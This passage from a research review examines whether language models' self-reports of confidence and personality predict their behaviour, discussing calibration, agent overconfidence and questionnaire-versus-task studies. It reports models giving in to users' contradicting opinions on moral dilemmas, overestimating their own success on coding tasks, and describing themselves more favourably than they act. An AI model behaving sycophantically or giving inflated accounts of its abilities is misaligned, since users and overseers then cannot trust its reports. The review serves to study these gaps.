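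Mixtral-8x7b's result on non-text data is more convincing, because a description of people in a photo that nobody attached can only be invented. The model said it could not handle such data and then answered as if it could, much as the models in SimpleToM stated a character's belief correctly but failed to use it. This is a real gap between self-report and behaviour, but it concerns admitting a limit rather than judging one's chances of success.

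A small gap can be equally misleading. ChatGPT's self-efficacy ratings differ from its performance scores by an average of 0.12, the smallest difference in the table. But its ratings all lie between 0.40 and 0.61, and a model that answered 0.50 to everything would have had an average difference of only 0.13.

Agreement between the original questionnaire and a reversed form, with "cannot" in place of "can", varied widely between models. Weighted kappa was 0.971 for GPT-4 and between 0.88 and 0.93 for GLM4, Llama3-70b and the two Mixtral models. It was about zero for ChatGPT (−0.01), Mistral-7b (0.00) and Qwen-Turbo (−0.08). Each kappa rests on only six pairs of ratings. Kappa is also low when a model's ratings hardly vary, so ChatGPT's result may not reflect large contradictions between its answers. Still, ratings that are inconsistent between the two forms are poor evidence of a model's self-efficacy.

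### Tools and image input

HoneSet and the prompts in *Recognizing Limits* (2024) both assume a model that handles only text and has no tools. The prompts state that a language model "cannot deal with non-text input" and has no access to external resources. Many current assistants can search the web and interpret images, so the correct answer to several of the six statements now depends on how the assistant is set up.

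Rerunning the old test could make an accurate model look overconfident. Suppose a model with image input rates itself 1.0 on non-text data, then receives the request about the photo and points out that no photo is attached. The judges would probably record that it did not show the ability, and its confidence rate would be close to 0. A better test would attach the photo in half the cases and provide a search tool for half of the requests for live information. The model should then complete the task when it has what it needs and otherwise say what is missing. Questions with false premises, such as how to charge a phone by photosynthesis, don't need this change.

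### Calibration and the Brier score

A model's confidence can be compared with its success if it states a probability for each task and the tester marks the result. Its predictions are calibrated if they come true as often as they say, so that it succeeds on 80 percent of the tasks to which it gives an 80 percent chance. The Brier score measures the error of individual predictions:

Brier score = average of (predicted probability − result)²

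The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's predicted probability of success and the result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster gets 0. If a model predicts 80 percent on every task and succeeds on half of them, its squared error is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on each success and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 on each failure, so its Brier score is 0.34.

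Part of that error is due to overconfidence and part to treating every task alike. To separate them, researchers also measure discrimination, usually with a statistic called AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. For a model that succeeds on half its tasks:

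| Predictions | Average prediction | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 80% | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| 50% on every task | 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% on tasks it solves, 70% on tasks it fails | 80% | 0.25 | 1.0 |

The model in the last row is as overconfident as the one in the first, but its predictions are far more useful because a user who accepted only the tasks it rated 90 percent would see no failures. The model in the second row is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help a user choose between tasks.

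### Predicting success before a task

Models appear to judge their own performance better on single examples than on whole kinds of task. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that models' ratings of their own skill, based on a task description, predicted success comparatively unreliably. On individual examples, models were often more accurate where their predictions were more extreme. This counts against questionnaires like Li and colleagues', which use one rating for a whole category.

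In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. They switched off hidden reasoning so that the models could not solve a task before making their prediction. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell as general capability rose, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

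In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each for one coding task. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1, and the researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve about half. An estimated 80 percent chance of success implies an expected gain of 60 cents per contract, but a model that accepts every contract will earn nothing on average. The researchers showed each model the outcomes of the contracts it had accepted, which comes close to the experience of success and failure that Bandura thought most important to self-efficacy.

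Failure affected the models very differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted far fewer contracts as the series went on, reached the ideal rate of about half by the fifth contract, and made a growing profit. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate and made almost no profit. No model's average prediction fell to 50 percent, however often it had failed.

The models' decisions were nevertheless approximately rational given their own estimates, so their self-reports matched their choices much better than their abilities. The procedure may explain some of this match, since giving a high estimate could make a model more likely to accept the contract for consistency. Still, the match suggests that poor decisions came mainly from inflated estimates rather than from a failure to act on them.

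There is no human baseline for these tasks. Barkan and colleagues cite a study by Cash and colleagues in which people and models predicted their accuracy on trivia and on interpreting hand-drawn illustrations. The models' predictions were typically at least as accurate as people's. Overconfidence alone therefore doesn't distinguish models from people.

### Predicting success during agent work

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models' predictions of their own success improve once work has begun. They asked ten models for a new estimate after each action on 499 software problems. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others.

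In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder software problems. A second agent built on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success before the work, during it and after seeing the proposed solution. In another version, the researchers told the second agent to search for bugs before giving an estimate.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | After bug search | Brier score, bug search | Brier score, constant prediction |
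|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The last column shows the Brier score for predicting the model's actual success rate on every task. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23. Even after the bug search, which gave the best Brier scores, every model did worse than this baseline. An agent does not know its success rate in advance, but a company that has logged a few hundred earlier tasks does, and would do better to rely on that record than on these estimates.

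Seeing the finished solution did not help the agents separate good work from bad. For all three models, AUROC was slightly higher for estimates made before the work than for those made after it (0.64 against 0.55 for Claude, for example), though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution draws the agent's attention away from how hard the problem is.

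Instructing agents to search for bugs reduced their overconfidence, but not always because they found bugs. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for correct solutions (11 points) as for incorrect ones (12 points), so it became more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. The same instruction could make an agent that usually succeeds underestimate itself. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more for incorrect solutions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

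Confidence fell during the work in Kaddour and colleagues' study, whereas it rose for the Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues'. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success dropped from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three quarters, which was below its real success rate. The estimate dropped on successful attempts as well as failed ones, so the drop barely helped predict which attempts would succeed. The two studies used different models and problems, but their prompts may explain much of the difference in results. Kaddour and colleagues told a separate agent to look for signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work whether it would succeed.

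### Effort and ability as alternatives to confidence

Other self-ratings may also predict a model's performance better than confidence does. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other scales, including ability, effort and pleasantness. Ability is the closest of these to self-efficacy. For most models, ratings of ability or effort separated right from wrong answers better than confidence did. Effort was most useful on reasoning tasks, and ability or confidence on factual recall. Using the best scale for each model instead of confidence raised AUROC, a measure of this separation, by an average of 7 to 10 points. That figure somewhat overstates the gain, because picking the best of several scales after seeing the results favours scales that did well by chance.

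Effort was also the least overoptimistic rating, but this finding is weaker. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had to convert effort ratings, such as 6 out of 10, into probabilities to compute a Brier score, and how well calibrated the ratings look depends on that conversion.

They then tested whether thinking about effort beforehand helps a model decide when to decline a hard question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2 percent right when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, it got 35.2 percent of its attempted answers right after considering its confidence and 39.4 percent after considering the effort required. Gemini 3 Flash's advance ratings also helped predict which answers would be wrong, but the model made little use of them, and its accuracy rose only from 52.4 to 53.0 percent.

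## Experiments that pair questionnaires with behavioural tasks

Researchers can check a model's stated confidence against its success at a task, but no single task can show whether a model is agreeable. For traits like agreeableness, they use experiments whose results correlate with the trait in people. They give a model both the questionnaire and the experiment, then check whether the scores are related.

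### How instruction tuning changes self-descriptions

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) began by comparing six small base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Each model answered the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation (self-control and the pursuit of goals) 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. The tuned models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. Their Big Five scores also varied about 40 percent less than those of the base models.

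These comparisons use logistic regression to predict from the trait scores whether a run came from a tuned model or a base model. The coefficient for openness was 1.48, which means that a run one standard deviation higher in openness had e^1.48 = 4.4 times the odds of coming from a tuned model. Han and colleagues incorrectly interpret the coefficient as a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations.

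In the tuned models, self-regulation rose with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and fell with neuroticism. Han and colleagues consider this profile coherent and mostly similar to that of people. But extraversion was the trait most strongly linked to self-regulation in the models, and studies of people disagree about whether the two are related. Social desirability bias would also produce these correlations.

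### Four experiments turned into prompts

Han and colleagues then gave four tasks to 12 tuned models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

The Columbia Card Task measures risk-taking. The prompt describes 32 face-down cards and gives the number of good and bad ones. Good cards earn points, while a bad card deducts points and ends the game. The model states how many cards it would turn over, and a higher number counts as more risk-taking.

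The Implicit Association Test measures bias by timing people as they sort words on a computer. Their speed shows which ideas they associate most readily. A model has no comparable reaction time, so it receives a list of words such as "peace" and "hostile" and has to write "Black" or "White" beside each one. The score runs from −1 to 1, and its distance from 0 is the size of the bias.

In the honesty task, the model answers a factual question in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. It then sees its answer again and rates its confidence a second time. This gives two scores, one for calibration and one for how well the two ratings agree.

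The sycophancy task uses moral dilemmas with no objectively correct answer. The model answers each dilemma yes or no. It then gets the same dilemma with a user's opinion that always contradicts its first answer. The score is the share of dilemmas on which the model changes its answer.

Han and colleagues used research on people to predict the direction of the relationship between each paired trait and task. For example, extraverts take more risks, and agreeable people conform more. They then tested, one model at a time, whether runs with higher trait scores also had higher task scores.

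About 24 percent of these associations were significant, and 52 percent of the significant ones ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The percentages reported for each trait are consistent with about 60 tests per trait, which suggests roughly 85 significant results out of 355. Chance would produce about 18 at the 5 percent level, so self-reports and behaviour may well have varied together in some models, though not as they do in people. Only Qwen3 235B matched the human direction clearly more often than chance, in 82 percent of its associations.

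Some of the expected directions are doubtful. Han and colleagues predict *more* sycophancy from respondents with high self-regulation, because winning someone over takes effort. This reasoning makes sense for a job interview but much less for a yes-or-no answer to a dilemma.

A more serious problem is that runs of the same model differed only in system prompt, temperature and chance. Kocielnik and colleagues, all but one of whom also worked on *The Personality Illusion*, later measured how stable such differences are. When a model took the Big Five Inventory twice under matching settings, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.01 to 0.10, depending on the trait. If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.05 and the task 0.5, even a perfect underlying relation would appear as a correlation of √(0.05 × 0.5) = 0.16, so the questionnaire could hardly have predicted behaviour in this design,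 whether or not models have traits.

### Giving the model an agreeable character

Persona prompts are a fairer test because they create larger differences. Han and colleagues told models, for instance, that they were a character who is "agreeable, supportive, compassionate", then used logistic regression to see which scores predicted whether a run used the persona. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds of the persona by about 52 (coefficient 3.95), while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03 (coefficient 0.03).

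The sycophancy coefficient varied from −0.05 to 0.32 across three wordings of the persona, and the highest value was significant. A persona described as disciplined and focused raised self-reported self-regulation but had no significant effect on behaviour in the card game.

It is also unclear whether the agreeable persona should have changed the answers. A compassionate person might hold firm on whether it is acceptable to sacrifice someone's life, regardless of what a stranger thinks. In other experiments, personas clearly affected choices that their descriptions directly concerned. *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) had a model play the dictator game, deciding how much of $100 to share with an anonymous coworker. Payouts changed with the strength of the HEXACO traits in the prompt, and the traits ranked in the same order as in studies of people. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors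 Using AI* (2026) reports that prompted altruism substantially changed play in games about sharing, but had little effect in games where generosity is irrelevant.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compared ways of describing the same disposition. Direct statements about risk moved a fitted measure of risk-taking from 0.00 to 1.35, where 1 means indifference to risk. Big Five descriptions moved it only from 0.07 to 0.92 and unintentionally changed how the agents learned. A persona can therefore change what a model does, but describing a broad trait is less precise than describing the intended behaviour directly.

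### Asking about the behaviour itself

Broad questionnaires may fail for the same reason. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this with the Theory of Planned Behavior, which Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. In this theory, the immediate cause of a deliberate act is the intention to perform it, which depends on the person's attitude to the act, whether they feel that others expect it (the subjective norm), and whether they believe they can do it (perceived behavioural control). The questions name a particular act, setting and time. Someone's intention to go running on Saturday morning should be a better predictor of whether they go than their general conscientiousness.

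The researchers wrote such questions about two strategies for each task. For the card game, a model rated from 1 to 7 how far it intended to follow a loss-averse strategy over the next 20 rounds, and gave a separate rating for a gain-seeking strategy. For the dilemmas, the two strategies were judging independently and deferring to the user when uncertain. No prompt told the model to act in line with its answers.

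They varied three factors, each with two settings:

- **Questionnaire:** the Big Five Inventory or the Theory of Planned Behavior.
- **Conversation:** the questionnaire and task in one conversation, or in separate ones.
- **Source of variation:** 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and random seed, or 30 personas, such as a former Olympic discus thrower.

The 11 models included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3.1, two Llama models and two Qwen models. The table gives average correlations without personas. For the Theory of Planned Behavior, these are correlations between endorsing a strategy and behaving in line with it.

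| Task | Scale | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Best Big Five trait, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.03 |

Within one conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour with an average correlation of 0.40, excluding the implicit bias task, while the Big Five predicted almost nothing. Across all four tasks, the correlation ranged from 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results also fit the theory less closely than the table suggests. Kocielnik and colleagues had matched sycophancy with the subjective norm because the task involves social pressure, but that scale's correlation with sycophancy was only 0.19.

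### Priming and common causes

A model's self-report can match its behaviour for two reasons. One is priming, since once a model has agreed that it will judge independently, that answer is part of the text it continues from. The other is a common cause, such as training that shaped both the self-report and the behaviour, which would make them match even if neither influenced the other.

Putting the questionnaire in a separate conversation removes the priming. For sycophancy, the correlation then fell from 0.47 to −0.07, although the models' self-reports stayed fairly similar. It was the behaviour that changed. Averages across the 11 models show how much any questionnaire affected what followed:

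| Earlier in the conversation | Dilemmas on which the model gave in | Cards turned over |
|---|---|---|
| No questionnaire | 55% | 8.9 |
| Big Five Inventory | 17% | 13.2 |
| Questions about independence, or about avoiding losses | 0% | 8.1 |
| Questions about deferring, or about seeking gains | 43% | 18.9 |

Models that had just answered the Big Five Inventory gave in far less often on the dilemmas and took more risks with the cards, although the inventory mentions neither. Even questions about deferring to the user made models defer less than no questions at all. An auditor who asked a model about its independence and then tested it in the same conversation could conclude that it never gives in, even though it gives in on many dilemmas when nobody has raised the subject.

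For honesty, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 when the questionnaire and the task were given in separate conversations, so priming cannot be the whole explanation. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training produced both the attitude and the behaviour. However, the separate conversations still shared a system prompt, which could have influenced both. Changing a model's internal activations would test for a common cause more directly.

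### What the average correlations hide

Hardly any of the models had a correlation near the average for honesty. In separate conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B had honesty correlations of 0.86 to 0.97, while seven of the other eight models were at 0.15 or below. Across all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Qwen3 235B had one of the strongest correlations in a shared conversation, at 0.72, but fell to −0.14 in separate ones.

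The negative figure for implicit bias probably comes from the scoring. If a model rates unbiased sorting 7 and fast, intuitive sorting 2, but then sorts words by stereotype every time, its behaviour fits the low-rated strategy well and the high-rated one badly. The correlation between ratings and fit is then strongly negative, even though the behaviour never changed.

Kocielnik and colleagues compare the result with compensatory effort in people, where someone who tries to suppress a bias may show more of it. They add that the models' self-reports and behaviour may both reflect training. The second reading is safer, because the models' bias was much the same whichever strategy the questions described. The models' answers favour fairness, but their sorting still follows stereotypes. This is a gap between self-report and behaviour, but it is not evidence that good intentions increase bias.

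The scoring affects the sycophancy and honesty results too. Each correlation rests on about 54 runs, 27 for each strategy, and on these tasks the runs form two clusters, one per strategy. A high correlation therefore reflects little more than one difference between the strategies, repeated 27 times. To check this, the researchers correlated the change in a model's ratings between the two strategies with the change in its behaviour. The correlation was −0.02 for sycophancy and 0.46 for the card game. The card game had the weakest of the positive correlations in the main analysis, but it provides the best evidence that a stronger intention goes with more of the behaviour. The same check does not work for honesty, because its two strategies are not opposites.

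Personas did not restore the link in separate conversations. They made self-reports much more repeatable, raising the correlation between two openness scores from 0.01 to 0.61, but the correlation between self-reports and behaviour reached only 0.09 for sycophancy and fell to 0.38 for honesty. The runs with personas are better evidence against the Big Five than the runs without them, because openness was repeatable and still predicted almost nothing.

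Even specific questions do not reliably show how a model will behave. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had models rate statements, then gave them situational judgment tests built from those statements. The relationship between ratings and choices was inconsistent, and for several traits, higher ratings generally went with less of the behaviour.

### How well traits predict behaviour in people

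Personality questionnaires predict specific behaviours only weakly in people too. Kocielnik and colleagues cite research going back to Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, in which correlations between a trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceed about 0.20. At that level, the trait accounts for 4 percent of the variation in the behaviour. Intentions measured in Ajzen's way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, which accounts for 22 percent of the variation. A weak correlation for a model's extraversion score is therefore not evidence that the model is less coherent than a person.

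The models' Big Five results fall short of even this low standard. Each correlation was based on about 27 runs, so a true correlation of 0.20 would be significant about one time in six. At that rate, about 15 of Kocielnik and colleagues' 88 correlations should have been significant in the expected direction, but only one was.

The figures of 0.40 for models and 0.47 for people are only loosely comparable, because the human figure comes from many people with different intentions, while the models' figure comes from one model at a time answering about two contrasting strategies. Comparing models with one another is closer to the human design. In that comparison, models with higher neuroticism scores turned over fewer cards, as expected, but models with higher openness scores were more biased, the opposite of what studies of people suggest. Both results are uncertain because they come from only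 11 models.

Human traits may also be the wrong ones to measure in a model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found almost no relation between models' answers and their behaviour, even when the questionnaire asked about habits specific to language models, such as refusing harmless requests.

### Tasks first tested on people

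The tasks may be at fault, since a card game that reveals something about people may have little to do with extraversion when a model plays it. For *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote new scenarios and kept only those that worked with human respondents. Each targets a single facet of a Big Five trait. In the scenario for aesthetic sensitivity, a facet of openness, the respondent is buying a plain metal cup for 99 points. They say how many extra points, from 0 to 99, they would pay to have it decorated, then explain their choice in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 rates the number and the explanation together from 1 to 5.

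Chinese-speaking participants completed the scenarios and the BFI-2. Over three rounds, Yang and colleagues rewrote scenarios whose scores did not correlate with the matching self-report. Eleven remained, with correlations from 0.21 for trust to 0.54 for productiveness. Most are higher than the usual 0.20, perhaps because a narrow facet predicts a closely matched choice better than a broad trait does. But rewriting scenarios until they correlate also lets some pass by chance. Each correlation comes from only 47 or 94 people, and the researchers have not repeated the test on a new sample. The LLM judge is a smaller concern, since 98.5 percent of its ratings in a sample of 200 were within one point of the median human rating.

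They then tested 14 models, with the questionnaire and scenarios in separate conversations, and computed

gap = average over the five traits of (self-report score − behaviour score)²

A difference of one point on every trait gives a gap of 1. The table shows some of the results, with neuroticism as an example:

| Respondent | Gap | Neuroticism, self-report | Neuroticism, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
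| People | 0.445 | 2.82 | 2.89 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.189 | 3.00 | 2.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.283 | 2.55 | 3.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.505 | 2.22 | 2.93 |
| GLM-5 | 1.789 | 1.08 | 3.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.834 | 1.89 | 3.56 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2.170 | 1.36 | 2.95 |

Eleven of the 14 models had a larger gap than people did. Qwen3 1.7B had the smallest gap. It rated itself near the midpoint on every trait and scored near the midpoint on most of the scenarios. This looks consistent but shows hardly any personality, as with the strings of neutral answers in Li and colleagues' benchmark.

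Some people report more neuroticism than they show and others report less, so the human averages for reported and observed neuroticism almost coincide. Nearly all the models, by contrast, described themselves as calmer than they acted, which fits social desirability bias. That bias does not explain every gap, however. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found an average difference of 22.7 percentage points between questionnaire scores and choices in concrete scenarios. The largest difference was for rash behaviour under strong emotion, where the models often described themselves as more impulsive than their choices showed.

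The scoring method creates part of the largest gaps between self-report and behaviour in *ActTraitBench*. Yang and colleagues convert the judge's ratings of behaviour by matching percentiles with people's questionnaire scores. If the calmest 30 percent of people share the lowest rating, a model with that rating receives their average self-report, which might be about 2. GLM-5 rated itself 1.08, so in that case it would show a gap however calmly it behaved. But its behaviour score of 3.39 is above the human average, so the conversion can't explain the whole gap.

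When seven of the models answered the questionnaire and the scenarios in one conversation, their average gap fell from 0.890 to 0.419, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 1.834 to 0.350. These results, from different tasks and mostly newer models, support Kocielnik and colleagues' finding that a shared conversation makes models look more consistent.

*ActTraitBench* also gives a more favourable picture of personas than *The Personality Illusion*. Yang and colleagues told models to play characters who should score 4 or 2 on a given trait, and measured how far the scores were from those targets. Behavioural scores were further from the targets than self-report scores in 12 of 14 models, with average errors of about 0.59 and 0.44 points respectively. A model that ignored the persona and always gave the same score between 2 and 4 would have an average error of exactly 1 point. Personas therefore changed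 behaviour in most of these models, though less accurately than they changed self-reports.

The gap narrowed further when the model had to name its traits, say which ones the situation involved and plan a consistent action before choosing. This reduced the average gap by 21 percent across 13 models. In a comparison on seven models, a simple reminder of the persona achieved most of the same benefit. Some inconsistency may therefore arise because the model does not apply the description to the choice unless prompted.

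### What a task in text can measure

Text experiments are good at isolating causes because a researcher can run the same model with and without a questionnaire and keep everything else the same. A person who has filled in a questionnaire can't forget it before the task. Kocielnik and colleagues used this comparison to show that the questions themselves changed the behaviour.

It is harder to say what the behaviour represents. The card game, for example, is partly an arithmetic problem. In one round that Kocielnik and colleagues used, each card earns 15 points, and two loss cards are hidden in the deck. Hitting one wipes out the round's gains and costs 75 points. A player who turns k of the 32 cards can expect

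points = (32 − k)(31 − k) / (32 × 31) × (15k + 75) − 75

The fraction is the chance of missing both loss cards. The expected score peaks at about 34 points when k = 7. Across all combinations of payoffs and loss cards in the study, the best number of cards to turn over averages about 8. Models that had seen no questionnaire turned over 8.9 on average, which Kocielnik and colleagues describe as a loss-averse default. But a player who only wanted the most points would do almost the same, so the score may reflect calculation as much as loss aversion.

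The bias task also measures something different when given as text. The original test infers associations from reaction times, which people find hard to control. In the text version, the model must explicitly assign each word to one group or the other, and the prompt allows no other answer. A model that would otherwise reject the question as absurd can avoid a biased score only by dividing the good and bad words evenly between the groups. Like the forced choices about values, the task shows what a model does when it can't decline.

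The prompts also assign a role. In the card game and the dilemmas, Kocielnik and colleagues told models to answer in the first person as participants in a behavioural study and not to mention being an AI. The points were worth nothing, and the answers affected no users. The behaviour, like a questionnaire score, may therefore reflect an imagined person.

A model's tendencies also depend on whether it is making decisions for itself, giving advice or carrying out tasks. *Your LLM, Your Style* compared the same models across these three settings. Their behavioural profiles correlated at 0.76 on average, but the figure ranged from 0.37 to 0.97. For some models, then, a cautious score in a card game is a poor predictor of whether they would advise a client to make a risky investment.

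## Self-reports compared with answers to everyday requests

Few users ask a model to turn over cards or sort words by race, so behaviour in those experiments may not carry over to ordinary use. Other researchers have compared questionnaire scores with models' replies to requests for advice, opinions and information. They mostly found weak relationships, but some of their methods could have hidden a real relationship.

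### Scoring ready-made replies

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. The models answered long and short versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (40 and 21 items) and the Big Five Inventory (44 and 10 items).

To measure behaviour, the researchers used Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real messages from chatbot logs, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, each with five ready-made replies. In an earlier study, 681 people rated how closely the replies resembled their own thinking and filled in the short questionnaires. A reply counts as benevolent, for example, if people's ratings of it correlated at 0.30 or more with their benevolence scores. This answers an objection to many behavioural tasks, that nobody has shown they relate to the trait in question.

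The models did not write replies of their own, because Song and colleagues considered labels for open-ended text too error-prone. They computed how probable each ready-made reply was as an answer to the message. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. It is always negative, and a number closer to 0 means a more probable reply. The score for a construct c is

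score(c) = average over messages of (average log-probability of that message's replies for c)

Suppose one message has a single benevolent reply with a log-probability of −150, and another has two, at −160 and −200. The second message averages −180, so the benevolence score is −165, the mean of −150 and −180. Averaging within each message first keeps a message with several benevolent replies from counting more than the others.

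The researchers then ranked the ten values and the five traits by each method and correlated the rankings. These are the averages over the eight models:

| Comparison | Values | Traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and replies | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and replies | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Long questionnaire and replies, scored per token | −0.04 | 0.17 |
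| Short questionnaire and replies, scored per token | −0.16 | 0.14 |

The averages conceal large differences between models. The correlation between the long values questionnaire and replies was 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B and −0.08 for Qwen3 30B.

Long replies get lower total log-probabilities because they have more tokens. If a typical token has a probability of 0.3, its natural logarithm is about −1.2, so 50 extra tokens lower the total by 60. That is more than the 43-point gap between Qwen 2.5 72B's highest-scoring value, benevolence, and its lowest, hedonism. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this penalty, but for values it also removed the weak agreement with the questionnaires. The finding that the two methods disagree is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how much they disagree.

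Neither scoring rule compares a reply with the other replies to the same message. Hedonism could score low because the hedonistic replies answer messages to which all five replies are improbable, even if the model gives the hedonistic reply the highest probability of the five. Subtracting the average for the five replies to each message first would have tested the model's preferences better.

### What a correlation of 0.3 can show

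The figure of 0.74 is too high to be a fair benchmark, because the short questionnaires are abridged versions of the long ones. A fairer comparison is how well questionnaires predict the same thing in people. Song and colleagues checked this by linking replies to constructs in one part of the human sample and testing the links in the rest. People identified more with replies that matched their questionnaire profiles, but the partial correlations were only 0.060 for values and 0.034 for traits. These correlations can't be compared directly with 0.3, because they come from single ratings, which are much noisier than a model's average over many replies. They do show that the questionnaires only weakly predict people's reactions to these replies too.

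Some of the links between replies and constructs are probably accidental. With about 46 raters per reply, an unrelated construct would reach a correlation of 0.30 about 2 percent of the time. The 520 replies and 15 constructs make 7,800 combinations, so chance alone should produce roughly 165 of the 514 links in the dataset. Accidental links add noise to the behavioural scores and lower their agreement with any questionnaire.

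The two methods also agree more closely on the highest-ranked values than the averages suggest. Benevolence is among the three highest values in all eight models by both methods, at least when the score is the total log-probability. Either the questionnaire or the replies would therefore be enough to show that a model leans towards kindness.

Ready-made replies may also differ from anything the model would write. The researchers sampled ten replies from each model for every message and ranked them with the five ready-made ones by how probable the model found each. The best ready-made reply had a median rank of 4 out of 15 overall, but 11 for both Gemma models. Typically, then, all ten of Gemma's own replies were more probable than any of the five used to score it. For the GPT-OSS models the median was 1, but this may only be because the ready-made replies were shorter than the models' own.

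### Recognising what an item measures

Models give similar answers to questionnaire items about the same construct, which some researchers take as a sign of a stable disposition. Song and colleagues measured this similarity with eta-squared, the share of variance in item scores explained by the construct an item belongs to. It was 0.53 for the long values questionnaire and 0.49 for the long trait questionnaire, compared with 0.23 and 0.09 with random construct labels. For the ready-made replies, eta-squared was no higher than with random labels.

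Their explanation is that questionnaire items are transparent, meaning a reader can easily tell what they measure. An item about having a forgiving nature obviously concerns agreeableness. A message about whether to bring a girlfriend along to a weekly cinema outing with a friend may also involve agreeableness, but nothing in the wording indicates it. The researchers asked seven of the models whether each item measured a given construct. Average F1 scores were 0.69 to 0.83 for the questionnaires and 0.09 for the messages with their replies. Answering "yes" every time would have scored about 0.12 on the messages, so the models did not recognise the constructs there at all. The accidental links may partly explain this, since no reader could recognise a link that arose by chance.

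A better test of this explanation is to make it less obvious what the questionnaire measures. The researchers rewrote all 84 items of the two long questionnaires, replacing "is talkative", for instance, with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. Eta-squared fell from 0.49 to 0.24 on the trait questionnaire and from 0.53 to 0.43 on the values questionnaire, though the second drop was not statistically significant.

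This supports the explanation for traits, but the new items may also be poorer measures. Someone who keeps talking after everyone else has finished could be tiresome rather than outgoing, so a respondent might reasonably rate the original and rewritten items differently. Giving the rewritten items to people would show how much the rewriting reduces consistency when a respondent does have the trait.

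Instruction tuning seems to strengthen the effect. In four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning raised average eta-squared from 0.42 to 0.61 on the original values items but left it at about 0.45 on the rewritten ones. The p-value was 0.0625, the lowest possible with four pairs. Tuning also changed the scores based on how models ranked ready-made replies, but it affected different values there than in the models' self-reports.

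### Demographic personas

Song and colleagues also gave seven models eight demographic personas and compared the resulting shifts in the models' values with differences between groups of people in the European Social Survey. They measured the similarity between the shifts and the differences by their cosine, which is 1 if the patterns match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

| Persona | Long values questionnaire | Ready-made replies |
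|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| No university degree | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| University degree | 0.10 | 0.35 |

On the questionnaire, the personas mostly produced realistic patterns, but the shifts were more than three times as large as the differences between real groups. For the ready-made replies, the average cosine was −0.03.

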